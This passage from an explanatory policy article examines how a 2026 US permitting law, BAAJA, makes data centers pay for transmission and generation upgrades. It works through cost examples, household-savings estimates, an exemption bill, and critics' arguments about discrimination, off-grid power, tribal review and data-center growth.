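It is also unclear how much existing data centers will pay. Whitehouse said the law would require "current and future data centers" to pay for upgrades, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Harder describes the 20-megawatt rule as applying only to new sites but doesn't say the same of the transmission charge. The two descriptions could both be right if the transmission charge applies to all data centers and the 20-megawatt rule only to new ones.

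Energy Secretary Chris Wright described a stricter law than Harder did. He told reporters that anyone developing a data center would have "to develop power to supply it." In Harder's account, a data center has to pay for the generation it makes necessary, and states may require it to secure new supply. Paying for a plant that opens in five years does much less to hold down next year's power prices than bringing a plant that is ready to run.

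The signed law kept the September bill's basic duty to pay for grid upgrades. Republicans blocked Merkley's effort to get votes on a list of amendments, and the Senate passed the bill without any amendments from rank-and-file members, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). One of the Oregon senators' proposals would have banned data centers on public lands. The sponsors circulated their own changes in November, including an exemption for some data centers, but left that exemption for a separate bill.

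### Charging for both the old grid and the new lines

FERC's older policy, set out in 1994, let a transmission owner charge a customer that needed an upgrade either an average share of the whole network's cost, including the upgrade, or the full cost of the upgrade alone. The owner could choose the higher amount but could not charge both. Letting it choose the higher amount protected existing customers from the cost of expensive upgrades, and the ban on charging both kept it from using its monopoly to overcharge new customers. BAAJA reverses that ban for data centers, which Harder considers the bill's most important change for them.

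In the earlier example, the utility's 1.2 million other customers have a combined peak demand of 2,000 megawatts, so a 500-megawatt data center accounts for 20% of the new peak. Suppose the existing transmission network costs $100 million a year and the data center needs new lines that cost either $22 million or $60 million a year.

| Cost of new lines | What the data center pays for | Data center pays | Others pay | Yearly change per other customer |
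|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million | Average share of the whole network | $24.4 million | $97.6 million | −$2 |
| $22 million | New lines only | $22 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $22 million | New lines and a share of the existing network | $42 million | $80 million | −$17 |
| $60 million | Average share of the whole network | $32 million | $128 million | +$23 |
| $60 million | New lines only | $60 million | $100 million | $0 |
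| $60 million | New lines and a share of the existing network | $80 million | $80 million | −$17 |

Under the older policy, the utility could charge the data center at most $24.4 million in the first case and $60 million in the second. Charging for both the new lines and a share of the existing network raises those amounts to $42 million and $80 million. The other customers save $17 each whatever the new lines cost, because the data center pays for all the new lines and one fifth of the existing network's cost.

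The saving is larger if the utility would otherwise have averaged the $60 million into everyone's rates, as utilities often do. Its other customers would pay $17 less a year instead of $23 more, a difference of $40.

Higher capacity prices could still outweigh the saving. Earlier, when the data center paid only for its upgrades, the rise in the capacity price left the average customer paying $30 more a year. If the data center also paid its share of existing transmission, the increase would fall to $14. Regulators could choose to eliminate the remaining increase by charging the data center a further $16.5 million a year.

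The only national estimate of the transmission charges comes from the consultancy Grid Strategies, with support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Goggin and colleagues estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion, which is $35 billion more than they might pay under the older policy. Heinrich's office, citing the estimate, said the payments would be made over the next decade, so the extra amount averages $3.5 billion a year. If that amount were spread evenly over all the electricity that customers other than data centers used in 2024, a household using 900 kWh a month would save about 81 cents a month, or just under $10 a year.

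King and colleagues, from the research firm Rhodium Group, project a larger saving of $50 to $78 per household in 2040. Their estimate combines the effects of the data center rules and of easier permitting, which would let cheaper power plants connect to the grid. Those plants probably account for much of the difference from the Grid Strategies figure, although the two estimates cover different years and costs. Even this saving is small and years away. By comparison, the price increase that federal forecasters expect for 2027 alone would add $54 to the same household's yearly bill. Both estimates assume the bill as the senators introduced it, without later exemptions.

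### FERC's June 2026 orders

FERC was already reviewing how large customers connect to the grid when Congress took up BAAJA. FERC's June 2026 "show cause" orders to regional grid operators stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash," according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

Consumer advocates from five states soon complained that the order to PJM did not address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). Network upgrades are improvements to the shared grid beyond a customer's own connection, such as a stronger line two counties away. A data center could pay for the substation at its site while households helped pay for that line.

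BAAJA requires data centers to pay for the new transmission needed to serve them, which settles the advocates' question in principle. PJM and FERC still have to work out which transmission improvements are needed for data centers.

### Comparison with the Ratepayer Protection Act

Both measures would make data centers pay for upgrades and provide financial security, but they differ most in who has to act.

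| | Ratepayer Protection Act | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Became law on December 3, 2026 |
| Threshold | 100 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Costs covered | Generation, transmission and distribution upgrades | The same upgrades, storage and a share of existing transmission |
| Charges above incremental cost | No provision | Allowed, to reduce other customers' bills |
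| Who must act | State commissions, which have to consider the standard | FERC and utilities on transmission, with wide latitude for states |
| Enforcement | No penalty for refusing the standard or missing a deadline | FERC can reject transmission rates that break the rules |
| Deadlines | One year for states to begin, two years to decide | Timing depends on new federal rules and utility rates |

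BAAJA is stronger in almost every row, but its new transmission charge probably won't apply in most of Texas, which has the country's second-largest concentration of data centers. FERC does not set transmission rates there, so Texans will depend mainly on their own regulators.

### The exemption bill

On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed S. 5848, a bill to amend it, after Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, obtained unanimous consent. The bill would exempt some data centers from the new charges. In *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, a critical post on the climate policy blog Hill Heat, Johnson (2026) reported that the sponsors originally planned the bill as a final technical amendment.

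Bloomberg, which Johnson quotes, reported that the exemption covers data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or "other communications-related services." A telephone company's equipment building would clearly qualify. The environmental law group Earthjustice warned that the wording could also cover cloud platforms such as Microsoft Azure and the data centers that run ChatGPT and Claude, though it acknowledged that the effect was uncertain. If that broad reading is correct, the exemption would cover many of the data centers that prompted the law.

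The cost to households would depend on how many sites qualified. If qualifying sites accounted for half of the extra transmission payments that Grid Strategies expects, households' average saving would fall from 81 cents a month to about 40 cents.

House leaders scheduled the bill for the week of December 7 under the same two-thirds procedure they had used for the Ratepayer Protection Act. Food & Water Watch organized calls against it. *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter to House leaders, criticized the Senate for passing the exemptions "with no debate and no vote." Members might support the bill for its other changes. For example, it would let FERC require transmission developers to restore land, and it would require developers to keep a record of their contacts with landowners.

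### Unequal treatment of one industry

A technology industry official, speaking anonymously to Harder, called parts of BAAJA an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment." The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) had made a related objection to the House bill. The center agreed that large customers should pay for the upgrades they need but wanted the rule to cover every industry.

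The objection is stronger against BAAJA because data centers now pay for existing lines as well as new ones. In the example with $60 million in new lines, the data center pays $160,000 a year per megawatt, four times as much as other customers. It pays $80 million a year in total, while a steel mill of the same size at the same site would pay no more than $60 million under the older policy.

Supporters reply that the industry's growth is also unusual. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told Harder he did not think he had seen such charges before, but that he hadn't seen growth like that of data centers either. Travis Fisher, a former Trump White House energy official at the libertarian Cato Institute, offered "mild support" despite his concern about the precedent. He argued that the provisions were consistent with the White House pledge that many large technology companies had signed. The pledge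 commits them to pay for new power and delivery equipment, but its published commitments do not mention paying for existing lines.

BAAJA gives regulators some protection against lawsuits over treating data centers less favorably than other large industrial customers. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* had described the Ratepayer Protection Act's focus on data centers as "potential fodder for lawsuits." Federal law already prohibits undue discrimination in transmission rates, but BAAJA expressly lets states treat data centers this way, which makes it harder to argue that Congress forbids it.

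### Off-grid power

The same official warned that stricter terms could encourage developers to build their own power systems and stay off the grid. In the example, the data center pays $20 million a year for a share of existing transmission. If the site uses 85% of its maximum power on average, that comes to about half a cent per kWh, compared with an average industrial price of 9.64 cents.

That charge alone is unlikely to drive many companies off the grid, since an isolated site needs spare generators in case one fails. But companies that connect also pay for upgrades, and developers facing a long wait for a connection already have a reason to build their own supply.

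An off-grid data center would not necessarily leave households worse off. It would need no new lines from the utility and would not bid up the regional capacity price, so other customers in the example would pay the same as before. If the data center connected to the grid, they would pay $14 more with the higher capacity price, or $17 less if that price stayed the same. Off-grid gas plants would still compete for turbines and fuel and would pollute the air nearby.

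### Weaker environmental and tribal review

Most environmental groups opposed BAAJA because of its permitting rules. Jen Duggan, who directs the Environmental Integrity Project, called it "a gift to some of the biggest polluters in America," ABC News reported. She also objected that a lame-duck Congress was rushing it through without public hearings.

Tribes objected to changes in the National Historic Preservation Act, which makes federal agencies consider a project's effects on historic places, including places sacred to tribes. The law narrows when such a review is required. S. 5848 would use the same test for historic preservation reviews as for environmental reviews. Except for large transportation projects, both reviews would be required only when a federal agency had "predominant control and responsibility." The National Congress of American Indians said that late revisions had not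 resolved its concerns about sacred places and Native sovereignty, according to Johnson. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted against BAAJA over the same issue.

Supporters say the law keeps the main protections while shortening delays that can last a decade or more. They also cite the climate benefits of new transmission lines, because many wind and solar farms cannot deliver power to cities without them. King and colleagues project that lines between regions would be built almost three times as fast as in the past decade. In their model, US greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 are 5 million to 148 million metric tons lower than without BAAJA.

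This projection contradicts critics who expect growth in fossil fuels to outweigh the gains from renewable energy, but the low end of the range is close to no change. The model also projects that liquefied natural gas exports would be 8% to 15% higher, and national emissions totals normally exclude gas burned abroad. Lower emissions would not resolve the tribes' objection, because a power line carrying wind energy can still damage a sacred site.

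### More data center growth

Critics also argue that BAAJA will bring more of the data centers that voters oppose. In a memo to congressional staff, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, Cha and Kircher (2026) predicted faster construction "with little or no affordability benefit." An official at the environmental nonprofit Oil Change International called the bill "a massive giveaway to the data center industry," Edwards reported. The climate group Evergreen Action argued the opposite in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026).

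The critics are probably right that data centers will grow faster. Blum notes that a lack of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure, and the law is meant to get power plants and lines built sooner. But new supply can hold down market prices, which the Ratepayer Protection Act would not have addressed, so the effect on bills depends on whether supply or demand grows first.

The available projections leave that open. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central forecast implies that data centers will add the equivalent of 52 gigawatts of constant demand between 2024 and 2030. King and colleagues expect BAAJA to add between 17 and 249 gigawatts of clean power by 2040. At the low end, the new plants could meet at most a third of that growth, even if they ran around the clock. At the high end, they could meet much more, but many might open years after the data centers, and households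 could pay higher prices in the meantime.

The law does little to let communities refuse a project. It creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which will offer local governments technical advice.

### Rules still to be written

Federal agencies must now implement the law, and Geman expects new lobbying over what data centers pay for grid services. FERC also has new work approving and planning transmission lines. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, writes that the commission's main question is how to set priorities. Neither Harder nor Geman mentions a deadline for the new transmission charges, so it is hard to predict when the charges will affect household bills.

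Regulators will have to determine which lines a data center made necessary, as states would have had to under the Ratepayer Protection Act. They will also have to measure its share of the existing network in a way that the data center can't avoid by running its own generators at the peak hour.

Households may not receive all of the savings. Goggin and colleagues say utilities would use the extra transmission payments to reduce charges to other customers. But state commissions divide a utility's transmission costs among classes of customers, so they could pass more of the savings to factories than to homes. States will also decide whether to use their optional powers, and a state that wants to attract data centers may impose nothing beyond the federal charges.

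Whitehouse and other Democrats have promised rigorous oversight of how the Trump administration carries out the law. Starting in January, their party will control the committees that can call FERC's commissioners to testify.
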